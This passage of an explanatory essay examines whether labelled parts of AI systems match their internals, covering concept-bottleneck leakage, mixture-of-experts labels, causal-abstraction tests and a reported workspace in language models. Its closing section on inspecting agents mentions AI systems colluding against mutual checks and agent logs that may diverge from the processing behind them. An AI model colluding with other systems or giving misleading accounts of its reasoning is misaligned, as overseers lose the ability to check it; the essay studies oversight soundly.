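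In this second network, supervising the modules didn't hurt performance, and it helped the network handle new kinds of question. After training on questions about maximums, the network scored 78 out of 100 on questions about minimums if its modules had been supervised and 32 if they hadn't. On photographs, however, networks with more accurate modules did no better on new kinds of sentence, and the network with the least accurate modules tended to do best. Good performance in new situations therefore isn't a reliable sign that the labels are right.

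### Concepts that carry more than their names

Concept bottleneck models label the numbers that pass between their parts. In a model that identifies birds, one part takes a photograph and gives each concept on a list, such as "curved beak", a score between 0 and 1. Another part predicts the species from these scores alone. A birdwatcher can read the scores to see why the model predicted a species, and can correct a wrong score to get a new prediction.

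The scores may contain information that their names don't mention, which researchers call leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it, task leakage, as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it, and Y is the correct answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

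Suppose there are three equally common species and "curved beak" is the only concept:

| Species | Beak | Model's score for "curved beak" |
|---|---|---|
| A | Curved | 0.9 |
| B | Curved | 0.7 |
| C | Straight | 0.1 |

The uncertainty about the bird's species is at first log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Knowing whether the beak is curved removes 0.918 bits, because it separates C from the others but leaves A and B equally likely. The best guess is then right two times out of three. The scores labelled "curved beak" distinguish all three species and remove the full 1.585 bits, so they leak 0.667 bits more than the beak's shape provides.

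If scores above 0.5 count as "curved", the model is right about every beak, so measuring its concept accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. But correcting a score can make the model misidentify the bird. Suppose the second part has learned that a score above 0.8 means species A. A birdwatcher looks at a bird of species B, sees that its beak is plainly curved, and raises the score from 0.7 to 1. The model then changes its answer from B to A.

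*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage for four designs, with one training run for each. The average task leakage was 0.052 for the standard bottleneck model and 0.098 for concept embedding models, which give each concept a list of numbers as well as a score. A design called ECBM had the lowest, 0.002, because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score can therefore mean the model isn't using the labelled numbers at all.

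### Where the extra information comes from

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of leakage in the field's standard test, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. One annotator had recorded which features were present in each photograph. Most researchers train instead on a majority vote for each species, so every photograph of a species gets the same 112 labels, even if the bird's tail is out of sight.

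The species-wide labels agree with the annotators' records in only about 82% of cases. Yet models trained on the species-wide labels get about 95% of them right, which is hard to do without sometimes reporting features that the photograph doesn't show. High concept accuracy on this test is therefore a reason to suspect the model's labels. (The suspicion shouldn't be too strong, because the annotators made mistakes, and a model that saw better than they did could also score above 82%.)

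The researchers trained classifiers to name the species from the annotators' records alone. The best was right 37.5% of the time, while a standard bottleneck model reached 72.6% and a concept embedding model 76.9%. A model could exceed 37.5% because a yes-or-no record leaves out finer detail that the model might detect, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

In the concept embedding model, some of the extra information reaches the output without passing through the concept scores. Trained with the annotators' records as labels, the model named 67.5% of the species correctly. A simple classifier that used only the model's concept scores got 52.2% right, and one that used its hidden lists of numbers got 68.6%. About 15 points of the model's accuracy therefore came from information that a person reading the scores would not see. The same gap was only 1 point in the standard model,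 so almost all of its extra information was in the scores.

To see how information about the species gets into the concept scores, Saralajew and colleagues restricted how much of the photograph each score could use. They trained the restricted models only to predict concepts, then measured how well a simple classifier could name the species from the scores.

| What each score can use | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
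|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patches 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patches 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Patches 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Much of the species information seems to come from outside the patch. However, the models with small patches also got worse at the concepts, and the researchers warn that changing this part of the network may alter more than the patch size. Some of the drop in accuracy is probably just poorer image recognition. Training for both tasks at once had a clearer effect. When the researchers trained the 33-pixel model to name the species as well, species accuracy from the scores rose from 43% to 55%, and concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

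Small patches also made it possible to check where each score came from. The patch with the strongest response was near the head 80% of the time for head concepts, but near the body only 18% of the time for body concepts, because the model mostly used the head for those too. Every photograph of a species has the same labels, so a head that identifies the species also predicts the colour of the breast. Training on the annotators' records reduced this problem, raising the figure for body concepts to 46%, though the figure for head concepts fell to 59%. But tail concepts reached only 8% and leg concepts 4%, so even after this training the concept labels were mostly false for some parts of the bird.

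The researchers tested the concept embedding model by blurring the part of the bird that a concept referred to. The concept's score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice as much as when they blurred a random area. The predicted species changed in 19% of cases. A birdwatcher could learn almost nothing from the scores about why the prediction had changed.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a proposed remedy: round every score to yes or no before predicting the answer. This works in the example with three species, but much less well with 112 concepts, because each species has its own pattern of yeses and noes, and a model can recognise the species first and then produce the pattern. With species-wide labels, the species could be predicted from the standard model's scores with 69.0% accuracy before rounding and 68.5% after.

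Saralajew and colleagues had more success by combining small patches, separate processing for each concept, scores that ignore the overall strength of the signal, and training on concepts alone. With the annotators' records as labels, the model's scores could be used to identify species with 25% accuracy. The records themselves allow 37.5%, so the scores no longer show signs of containing extra information about species, but 25% is too low for most people to find the model useful for identifying birds.

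They don't regard all leakage as a fault, and cite Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that a model may need some of it when its list of concepts is incomplete. This is true of the three species. If "curved beak" is the only concept on the list, a score that reflects only beak shape can't tell A from B. However, the designer could add a score labelled "other evidence" for the extra information. The model might then be just as accurate, and the birdwatcher would know how much of the model's answer the named concepts could not explain.

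### What experts specialise in

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models. Their designers replace some of the layers with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. Most experts are idle at any moment, which saves computation. Designers don't usually assign subjects to the experts, though the name suggests a division of knowledge.

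Good performance doesn't show that the experts have divided the work among themselves. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this on invented problems for which they knew the ideal division. In the simplest kind, the network received two numbers and the name of a rule, and each rule weighted the numbers differently:

y = αx₁ + βx₂

There were as many modules as rules, so each module could have learned one rule. Across about 20,000 trained models, the modular ones generally did better than the undivided ones, but often only slightly, and their modules had specialised poorly. In one case, one module was never active while another covered two rules. Models in which the researchers assigned one module to each rule did best, especially when there were many rules. A division of labour would therefore have improved performance, but ordinary training did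 not produce it.

Equal use of the modules isn't evidence that they specialise, because a router that assigned work at random would also use them equally, and none of them would have a speciality.

More recent studies have looked at experts in real language models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) lists some very narrow specialities for single experts, such as technical terms in computer science or possessive apostrophes in English. Most people would imagine something very different from the word "expert".

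*Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (2025) applies a broader label, "cognitive experts", to parts of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. Amplifying two of these experts in DeepSeek-R1 improved its results on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers had used the same problems to choose the experts, but the improvement carried over to the 2025 problems, so it was not just a result of choosing experts to suit one set of questions. This is good evidence that the two experts affect mathematical reasoning, but weaker evidence that the label "cognitive" fits them, since amplifying an expert that merely made the model write longer answers might also help.

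*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) describes two controls that could test such labels. To find out whether certain experts hold a particular fact, the researchers deactivate between 1 and 25 of them, at most about 0.3% of the total, and ask the model about the fact. As a first control, they deactivate the same number of randomly chosen experts. If the model also fails then, losing that many experts is enough to explain the failure. As a second control, they deactivate the experts identified for a different question. If the model fails then, those experts do more than hold one fact, and the label is too narrow.

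### Experts named after brain networks

The best case for labelled parts comes from language models whose designers chose the experts' jobs in advance. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, copied each layer of an existing language model four times and named the copies after functions of brain networks: language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. A router sends each token to one of the four experts at every layer. The training had three stages:

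1. The researchers took 3,055 problems with step-by-step solutions, most of them written by a language model, and had another model assign each sentence to one of the experts. They then trained each expert on its own sentences.
2. They froze the experts and trained only the routers on the same problems.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples, without telling it which expert to use.

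The third stage used about 300 times as many examples as the first, but the experts largely kept their specialities. The researchers then removed them one at a time. Without the logic expert, the model did much worse on two sets of mathematics problems, and without the social expert it did slightly better on them. Without the language expert, it did much worse on every benchmark. On a broad test of academic subjects, some groups of subjects depended on particular experts, while on another collection of reasoning tasks, several experts contributed to the same task.

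These results match the labels, and the router's choices give the labels some independent support. In an unrelated study, people had rated 1,000 short sentences for how much they were about mental states. The router was more likely to choose the social expert for sentences with higher ratings (a correlation of 0.7). This is better evidence than the tests in which a language model wrote new questions for each expert, because those questions were based on the same descriptions of the experts that the researchers had used to prepare the training data.

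The label "logic" may be too broad, though. About 60% of the problems the researchers chose for this expert were mathematical, and removing it had the clearest effects on mathematics. An expert that handled only mathematics would have produced the same effects. If "logic" is the right label, removing the expert should also make logic puzzles without numbers much harder for the model, which could be tested.

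The evidence that the experts match brain networks is weaker still. Neuroscientists find a person's language regions by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during strings of non-words, and they use similar tests for other networks. When AlKhamissi and colleagues applied these tests to the models, the test for difficult reasoning picked out the logic expert. The language test mostly picked out the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones. The test for thinking about other minds did not isolate the social expert well, but it had only 10 pairs of items, so that result may not mean much.

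Some of this structure develops without labels. Han and colleagues found partly separate neurons for language and three kinds of reasoning in models that nobody had trained to divide them. AlKhamissi and colleagues may have succeeded partly because their labels followed a division that language models tend to develop anyway. Labels that fit that division less well might not survive the third stage as well. The largest model AlKhamissi and colleagues tested had 3 billion parameters.

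### Training a part to deserve its name

The most important condition is that someone trains the part on the job its label names, using examples in which that job and its usual shortcuts give different results. The hospital robot's perceive box learned to choose because its designer trained it on whether trips went well. She could instead train it on pictures labelled for obstacles. The pictures would have to include some where the robot should go on despite an obstacle, such as a curtain it can push aside. Without them, a box that had learned to choose would score as well as one that detected obstacles.

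She also has to keep the rest of the system from changing the box's job. If she later trained perceive and decide together on the success of trips, perceive's output could start to carry hints about what to do, as the bird concepts did when the model also had to name the species. She can avoid this by freezing perceive before she trains decide. She should also keep the camera picture out of decide's input, because decide may otherwise learn to do the seeing itself, as the flexible "count" did.

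AlKhamissi and colleagues did train the whole model together at the end, and their experts largely kept their assigned functions. One possible reason is that improving a logic expert's logic can also improve the model's answers. A "curved beak" score, however, matches its label only if it describes just the beak, and adding other information to the score can often improve the answers more. If this is right, labels for broad kinds of work should stay accurate after joint training more often than labels for specific facts, and designers should freeze the parts that report specific facts.

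## What makes a diagram true of a running system

Training a part of a system to do the job its label names can make a diagram more accurate, but that leaves open whether the boxes must match parts of the system or need only summarise what it can do. Philosophers have argued over this for years, and neural network researchers have found a way to test part of the question experimentally.

### Mechanism sketches

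In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that a functional diagram explains something only if it is a sketch of a mechanism. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activity produces whatever needs explaining. A sketch of one leaves out details, and may include boxes whose contents nobody knows yet. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To explain an ability, a diagram has to describe what produces it.
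2. Mechanisms produce abilities.
3. If the boxes don't correspond to parts of a mechanism, the diagram only redescribes the ability or suggests how some system might have it.
4. So a functional diagram that explains an ability must describe its mechanism, though it omits some of the structure.

In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post about a paper he co-wrote, Piccinini concludes that if the paper's argument is sound, psychologists and neuroscientists describe the same mechanisms, and psychology has no separate kind of explanation.

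Daniel Weiskopf rejected step 3 in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2011). Suppose a psychologist explains how a child does division by listing simpler abilities, such as copying numbers and multiplying, and the order in which she uses them. These are abilities of the child, not of parts of her brain. Weiskopf's case for calling this an explanation has five steps:

1. Whether a diagram shows how a system works, or only how it might work, depends on the evidence for it.
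2. Psychologists can get such evidence without identifying any parts, for example by testing the child's multiplication separately.
3. They can also make the analysis more accurate and more detailed without identifying parts.
4. An accurate, well-supported analysis explains an ability if it also answers questions about what would happen in other circumstances.
5. So a diagram can explain an ability even if its boxes don't correspond to parts.

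Weiskopf extends this to models that do have components. ALCOVE and SUSTAIN are computer models of how people sort things into categories. ALCOVE compares a new object with every example it has stored, while SUSTAIN mostly compares it with averages of similar examples. Psychologists can test which model fits people better by asking people to classify objects that the two models would classify differently. They don't have to find the stored examples in the brain first, and Weiskopf allows that some components of a successful model may match no part of the brain at all.

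Mark Povich accepts Weiskopf's standard that an explanation should answer a range of what-if questions and help people control the phenomenon. But he thinks ALCOVE and SUSTAIN meet it because they are sketches of mechanisms. He relies on a kind of brain imaging in which researchers use the model to calculate a quantity on each trial, such as the similarity between an object and the stored examples, and look for a region whose activity varies with it. Finding such a region would be only a weak reason to map the corresponding box onto it, because activity in one region can vary with a quantity that another region computes.

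*Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* suggests that the disagreement may be about the nature of tasks. Any system that adds three numbers two at a time has to add one pair first, whatever the system is made of. If tasks have this kind of structure of their own, analyzing a task can explain something without describing a mechanism.

However "explain" is defined, the two kinds of diagram differ in which interventions they can predict the effects of. The analysis of division predicts what will happen if the child forgets her multiplication tables but, like any functional summary, it doesn't predict what a lesion will do. It can be true and useful without being a faithful diagram in the sense used here. Weiskopf seems right about explanation, and Piccinini and Craver are right that predictions about changes inside a system need a mapping onto the system.

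They still need to say what counts as a part. If only pieces of tissue or groups of neurons count, a diagram has no parts to describe in the networks where Saha and colleagues could separate two tasks only by rotating the axes. If any pattern of activity counts, almost every diagram can be a sketch of a mechanism, so calling a diagram one tells us little.

### Swapping values inside a network

Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed an exact test of a mapping in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). A diagram is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a value in one of its boxes has the same effect as changing the matching activity in the network. One of their examples is a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the diagram says that the network adds the first two and then adds the third, and that a certain location, meaning a group of neurons, stores the first sum. A researcher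 can test this with an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 7) and record the activity at the location.
2. Run it on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the location with the recorded activity.
3. Make the same change in the diagram. The first sum becomes 4 + 5 instead of 1 + 2, and adding 3 gives 12.
4. Check whether the network also answers 12.

Other answers suggest that the location does something else.

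| What the location contributes | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| The first number | 9 |
| The third number | 10 |
| The sum of the first two | 12 |
| The sum of the last two | 13 |
| The sum of all three | 16 |

One swap is not enough. A location that stores the sum of the first and third numbers would also give 13, because 4 + 2 + 7 is 13. Taking the activity from a run on (4, 9, 7) would distinguish them, giving 17 for the last two numbers and 13 for the first and third. The full test therefore covers every pair of inputs. If b is the input to the run that the researcher changes and s is the input that supplies the new value, the diagram is exactly right when

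N(b, with L set to L(s)) = D(b, with S set to S(s))

for all b and s. Here N is the network's answer, D is the diagram's answer, L is the activity at the location and S is the value in the box. With whole numbers from 1 to 10 there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so researchers usually test a sample. They report the share of swaps on which the two answers agree, called interchange intervention accuracy.

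The test improves on probing, an older method in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read a value from the neurons. A probe can find the sum of the first two numbers even if the rest of the network ignores it, in which case the swap would leave the answer at 6.

But a location that holds the first two numbers side by side instead of their sum also gives 12, and it passes every other swap too. The test shows that the rest of the network uses the location as it would use a sum, but not that the addition has already happened. To find that out, a researcher would have to overwrite only part of the location.

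*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies the test to GPT-2 small, which the researchers trained to add three numbers. They score five diagrams at each layer: one in which the network has added nothing yet, three in which it has added one of the possible pairs, and one in which it has added all three numbers. The study deals with diagrams that are only partly faithful. An overall accuracy of 70% might mean that such a diagram is right for some kinds of input and wrong for others, or that it is unreliable for every kind.

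Geiger and colleagues have also used swaps to train networks. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), they train a network to bring its answer after a swap closer to the diagram's answer. A designer can use this method to make a diagram true of a network even without labelled examples of what each box should output.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory and mentions applications to weather patterns and human brains as well as networks. The theory is the same in each case, but the experiment isn't always possible. Nobody can record the exact activity of a patient's word store and recreate it while the patient processes another sentence, so Lichtheim had to rely on the effects of brain damage.

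### When the mapping does the work

A network rarely keeps each value in its own neurons, so researchers usually describe its activity along new axes before swapping values. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Geiger and colleagues use machine learning to find a rotation of the axes that makes the swaps succeed. Searching for a rotation makes it easier for a diagram to pass the test, and allowing more flexible mappings makes it easier still.

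Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets these conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible answer.
- The network has room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
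- The network does the task correctly.

An unrestricted mapping can make a false diagram pass the test. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, starting with x and y. One location holds x + y + 0.001y, another holds z, and the network adds the two and rounds the result. For (1, 2, 3) the locations hold 3.002 and 3, and the answer is 6. The network doesn't use the thousandths, but the mapping can use them to recover y = 2 and then x = 1, and so describe the state as "the last two numbers add up to 5, and the first is 1". The researcher replaces 5 with 12, the sum of 5 and 7, and the mapping converts the new description into activity that makes the network answer 13. The diagram in which the last two numbers are added first therefore passes, but only because the mapping computes that sum for the network.

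Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. Their task was to complete sentences such as the one about Mary and John, and their algorithm had one box, which recorded the order of the names. When the mapping was an eight-layer network, the algorithm matched a language model of 410 million parameters almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. It even matched models with random weights. A linear mapping came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

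The flexible mapping failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data. It had learned something about the training names rather than a general way to find the order of names in the model. Sutter and colleagues call the mapping in their proof a form of extreme overfitting.

In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam similarly argued that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a device with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. For example, an automaton might go through the states A, B, A, B. The rock's exact physical state is slightly different at each of four moments. If we call its states at the first and third moments "A" and the other two "B", the rock has gone through the same sequence.

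The usual reply is that a system implements an automaton only if it would also have gone through the right states in other circumstances. Putnam's list covers only one history of the rock, not what would have happened if it had started in state B. In 1996 David Chalmers added that the automaton's state should have several components, each mapped onto a separate part of the system. But neither requirement excludes the mappings in Sutter and colleagues' proof, because they also hold in other circumstances and create separate parts by first rearranging the whole layer.

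Two restrictions on the mapping together block both kinds of trick. The first is to fix the mapping before the test, then apply it to new kinds of input and intervention. Putnam's list fails because it has no entry for the rock's next state, and the mapping that had learned particular names fails on new ones. The second is to keep the mapping too simple to perform the diagram's computation itself, for example by letting it choose neurons or rotate axes but not compute sums of its own. Trying the same kind of mapping on an untrained network is a useful check. If the diagram matches that network too, the match is little evidence of what training produced.

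Under these restrictions, a correct diagram could still fail the test, because a network may encode a value in a way that no simple mapping can find. Sutter and colleagues know of no general way to balance the two risks and recommend deciding case by case.

More than one diagram can also pass with a simple mapping. If a layer holds the three numbers in separate neurons, one rotation gives a direction for the sum of the first two and another gives a direction for the sum of the last two. Swapping along the first direction gives 12 and swapping along the second gives 13, as the two diagrams predict, even though the network has not yet added anything at this layer. To test which sum the network computes first, a researcher should look for a later layer where only one of the diagrams passes. Craver objected to functional analyses because several could be true of one system, and diagrams that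 map onto a mechanism can have the same problem.

### Comparing a drawing with source code

Software engineers have a less demanding test. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, in *Software Reflexion Models* (1995), observe that engineers' box-and-arrow sketches are almost always inaccurate about the source code. Their method finds the differences:

1. The engineer draws the boxes and arrows that she expects.
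2. A tool extracts a list of interactions from the code, such as which function calls which.
3. The engineer writes rules that assign files or functions to boxes.
4. The tool compares the extracted interactions with her arrows. It marks interactions that she didn't draw as divergences, and arrows with no matching interaction as absences.

In an example from the University of British Columbia, the tool checks a drawing of a compiler. It finds two unexpected calls between the parts named "CodeGen" and "SymTab", and no calls where the drawing has an arrow between "CodeGen" and "Object". The engineer can then correct the drawing, the code or the rules.

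An engineer doesn't have to map the whole program. Murphy (1996), in *The Software Reflexion Model Technique*, says that she can start with rough rules, refine them where necessary, and stop when the result is good enough for the job. According to the Software Practices Lab, a developer at Microsoft used the method in an experimental reorganisation of the code for Excel. Rules based on file names make it hard to use the tricks in Sutter and colleagues' proof, though an engineer who assigned every file to the same box would never see a divergence.

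The check works best on claims about which parts call which. It would catch the version of the hospital robot that uses one network for both perceiving and deciding, because both boxes call the same code. But if it extracts only calls, it misses information that travels in other ways. The knowledge sources in Hearsay-II never called one another, so the check would find no arrows between them, even though one program's phrases influenced another's words. It would also miss the file through which the perceive box influences the robot's speed.

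Extracting reads and writes of shared variables would reveal more of these routes, but a static check finds only what the code allows, not when or how often it happens. In the Therac-25, it would have shown that the keyboard task and the treatment task shared data, but not that a correction within eight seconds could leave the machine with settings for two different treatments.

The University of British Columbia's *Reflexion Models* says that an older version of the tool could also use structure extracted from a running system. That structure shows which interactions occur, but only in the recorded runs. A few recordings could easily miss the moment when the Therac-25's one-byte counter returned to zero. Neither version can show what happens inside a trained network, because the code performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the network has learned.

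### A workspace inside a language model

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported signs of a global workspace in the company's Claude models. In global workspace theory, on which LIDA is based, specialised processes compete, and the winner's content becomes available to all the others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that language models have developed something with a similar function without anyone designing it.

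To find it, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in activity at each layer affects the final layer:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activity at one position in the text, and h_final is the final layer's activity at that position or a later one. They averaged over 1,000 passages. Combining J with the weights that turn the final layer's activity into words gives a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. Activity in that direction makes the model more likely to say the word, now or later. The J-space, as they call it, is the set of patterns that a few of these directions can form together. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

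This mapping avoids the worst of the triviality problem because it is linear and the researchers derived it from general text instead of training it to make their swaps succeed. They chose the layers and sometimes the strength of a swap, but this gave them much less freedom than an eight-layer network would.

The evidence for the label is good if the label means the model can report and reason with what is in the J-space. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-space at the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. On 50 questions that needed an unspoken step like this, random swaps within a category produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The "spider" direction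 might already have contained a trace of "8", as a bird concept can contain information about the species. But swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which suggests the model used the concept to find the answer.

A workspace should also make one item available to many processes. The researchers tested this by swapping concepts such as countries and months in 16 kinds of question, using the same swap whether the question was about a country's capital, language or continent. The swap produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and a stronger swap did so in 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the method may fail to find them there. In either case, a diagram that predicts about half the results is useful but far from an exact causal abstraction.

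Their best evidence about arrows comes from blocking a route. For 90 questions, they used another method to find the pattern of activity for the unspoken concept, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the part inside changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it as predicted in 28%, but this fell to 6% when they also held the concept's activity in the J-space at its normal level. Most of the remainder's influence therefore went through the J-space. This supports an arrow from the J-space to the answer and suggests that little of the information took another route.

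That result is limited to tasks of this kind. When a model breaks lines at a fixed width, it has to keep track of how many characters it has written, but the count doesn't appear in the J-space unless someone asks for it. The same information can therefore take different routes, so a diagram that sends everything through the workspace would be wrong. The researchers don't claim that everything goes through it, or that the rest of the model consists of encapsulated processors as in the brain theory.

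The case for separate parts is weaker. Removing the strongest J-space directions across many layers reduced accuracy on questions with an unspoken step to almost zero, while the model could still judge sentiment and find answers in a passage. But the tasks it could still do may just be easier. A more careful experiment used several tasks that all depend on the language of a passage. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model called a Spanish passage French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence.

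This shows that different tasks use the language of the passage in different ways. But Gurnee and colleagues did not find damage elsewhere that stopped the model from continuing a passage while sparing its ability to name the language, so they have only half of a double dissociation. The J-space is also a poor candidate for a separate part. About 25 of its directions are active at a time, and the active set changes from moment to moment. In the middle layers, all its directions together span most of the model's representational space.

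One proposal is that tasks which don't need the J-space could count as automatic by definition. It would then be impossible to refute the claim that deliberate tasks need the J-space and automatic tasks don't. The claim is more informative if researchers decide which tasks are automatic before they remove anything.

The claim about order is partly true by design, because a language model runs its layers in sequence. The researchers add evidence about which steps happen at which layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top J-space reading is first 21, then 42 about eight layers later (on a 100-layer scale), and 49 near the end. Interventions confirmed that the model uses these values at those depths. However, all three values rise together in earlier layers before they separate, which looks more like a cascade than a series of stages.

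The researchers also gave a model mixtures of two country names. Early layers represented the mixture roughly in proportion, but from about 38% of the way through the model, the activity was usually close to the activity for one country or the other. This resembles a prediction of the brain theory, in which one interpretation suddenly wins as it enters the workspace. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop that version of the theory, say in their invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), that the Anthropic report changed while they were writing, partly in response to their questions. In the brain theory, signals also return to earlier areas through loops. A language model has no such loops within a single pass, so a workspace diagram with return arrows would show the wrong order of processing.

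## Inspecting AI agents built from labelled parts

A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model tools, memory and often a named role, and lets it act over many steps. Its designers usually start with a diagram, whereas the Anthropic researchers had to measure the inside of a language model before they could draw its workspace. The diagram might show a planner, a critic that reviews the plans, a memory and some tools, with arrows for the messages between them. An inspector working for the developer, a customer or a regulator may receive little more than this diagram and a log of the messages.

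### The case for readable parts

Luke Muehlhauser summarised the older view of transparency in *Transparency in safety-critical systems* (2013). Testing a program from outside gives people some confidence in it, but understanding how it works lets them check it in other ways, such as proving that it meets a written specification. The most capable methods, including neural networks, tended to be the least transparent. Logic-based programs were easier to examine because their knowledge was written in sentences with exact meanings.

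Muehlhauser also asked whether this ranking would hold for larger systems. A program with 200 logical rules may be easier to follow than a network of 200 probabilities, but that might not be true with 100,000 of each. Some of a system's transparency may also come from the tools people use to inspect it.

A language-model agent doesn't fit neatly into this ranking, because it consists of opaque networks that exchange readable text. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gave a general argument for building AI from parts. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a bounded task such as translation, and saw no need for a single agent to do everything. His case for being able to inspect and control such a system includes these claims:

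1. A part can be opaque inside and still have a transparent function. An inspector who can't read a translation network can know what text goes in, what comes out and what the network is for.
2. Limiting the information and resources that a part receives limits what it can do.
3. Several systems can compete at the same job and check one another. Collusion between them is fragile and easy to disrupt.
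4. Developers already build large systems by combining components, so they don't have to cut up a finished mind to get separate parts.

Drexler thinks these features reduce the problem of controlling advanced AI but do not solve it. He later described "open agencies", in which separate systems propose plans, criticise them, and carry out the one that people choose.

Seth Herd, who had spent about 20 years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, applied a similar idea to language models in a 2023 forum post, *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*. He reprinted a diagram of ACT-R and suggested that new programs such as AutoGPT had put a language model where ACT-R has its production rules. AutoGPT worked roughly like this:

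1. The user writes a goal in ordinary language.
2. A scripted prompt asks the model to divide the goal into subgoals.
3. The model chooses an action for one subgoal, such as a web search.
4. The program calls the model again to judge whether the action succeeded, then tries again or moves on.
5. The program saves text from each step, and later pastes related passages back into the model's prompt.

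Every step produces readable text, so if the program misunderstands the goal at step 2, an inspector can see the mistake before step 3 turns it into an action. The designer can also add a step that compares each plan with the user's goals and asks a person to look at doubtful ones. Herd expected developers to build these systems anyway because they are useful. His most persuasive point is that nobody would therefore have to give up much performance to get the readable text.

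He acknowledged that nobody knew how much processing went on behind each piece of text, and that the text might come to differ from the processing that produced it. The transcripts would soon be too long to read, so people would need other tools to find the important passages. He also thought the cost of calling large models might lead developers to build systems that work mainly in something other than natural language.

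A more basic problem with AutoGPT's diagram is that the same model plans at step 2, acts at step 3 and judges at step 4, much as one network served two boxes in the hospital robot. The log is good evidence of what passed between the boxes, but it doesn't show that they are separate parts. The model may also miss its own planning mistakes when it judges at step 4.

### Why the parts may blur

Suppose a developer builds an agent with separate parts for its goals, its model of the world and its planning. A world model that could serve any goal has to record many distinctions that this agent will never need. A model that sorts corridors into "worth taking" and "not worth taking" can be smaller and faster, but it contains part of the agent's goals. If the developer trains all the parts together on results, the planner may also learn habits that serve those goals. An inspector who then edits the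 goals part would change the agent's behaviour less than the diagram suggests.

This worry seems realistic, because the bird classifiers' concept scores took on information about species when the researchers trained the classifiers for both tasks. But it applies mainly to parts that developers train together. If a developer connects finished models with text without training them further, their roles can't blur in this way. Drexler accepts that end-to-end training tends to produce black boxes, but answers that each box can still have a limited scope. That answer works as long as the developer trains each service separately and doesn't later train the whole collection on its joint results.

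Cole Wyeth makes a broader argument in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), which he describes as intuitive speculation. He thinks it is possible to write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that the algorithm would look like noise after it had learned enough. He gives several reasons:

- The procedure for training a language model is already fairly simple, but the trained model is extremely complicated.
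- Shane Legg proved that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself.
- If a program compresses its knowledge as far as possible, no regularities remain in the result, because any regularity would allow more compression. To an outsider it looks random.

One commenter on his post asks whether the source code would contain the fact that tyres are usually black. If it did, it would also have to contain countless other facts, and would be as hard to read as a neural network. If it didn't, the program would have to learn about tyres, and an inspector couldn't tell from the code what it had learned.

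This is a convincing argument that a capable system can't be simple as a whole, but it doesn't show that nobody can divide the system into readable parts. An encyclopaedia is complicated too, but a reader can look up tyres in it. Compressing it as far as possible would destroy the alphabetical order, but a publisher can accept a thicker book that people can use. Similarly, an agent's designer can have it learn by adding notes to a text memory instead of changing the model's weights. An inspector can't search the weights for what the agent has learned, but she can search the notes, at least until there are too many contradictory ones to make sense of.

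### How often agents leave their roles

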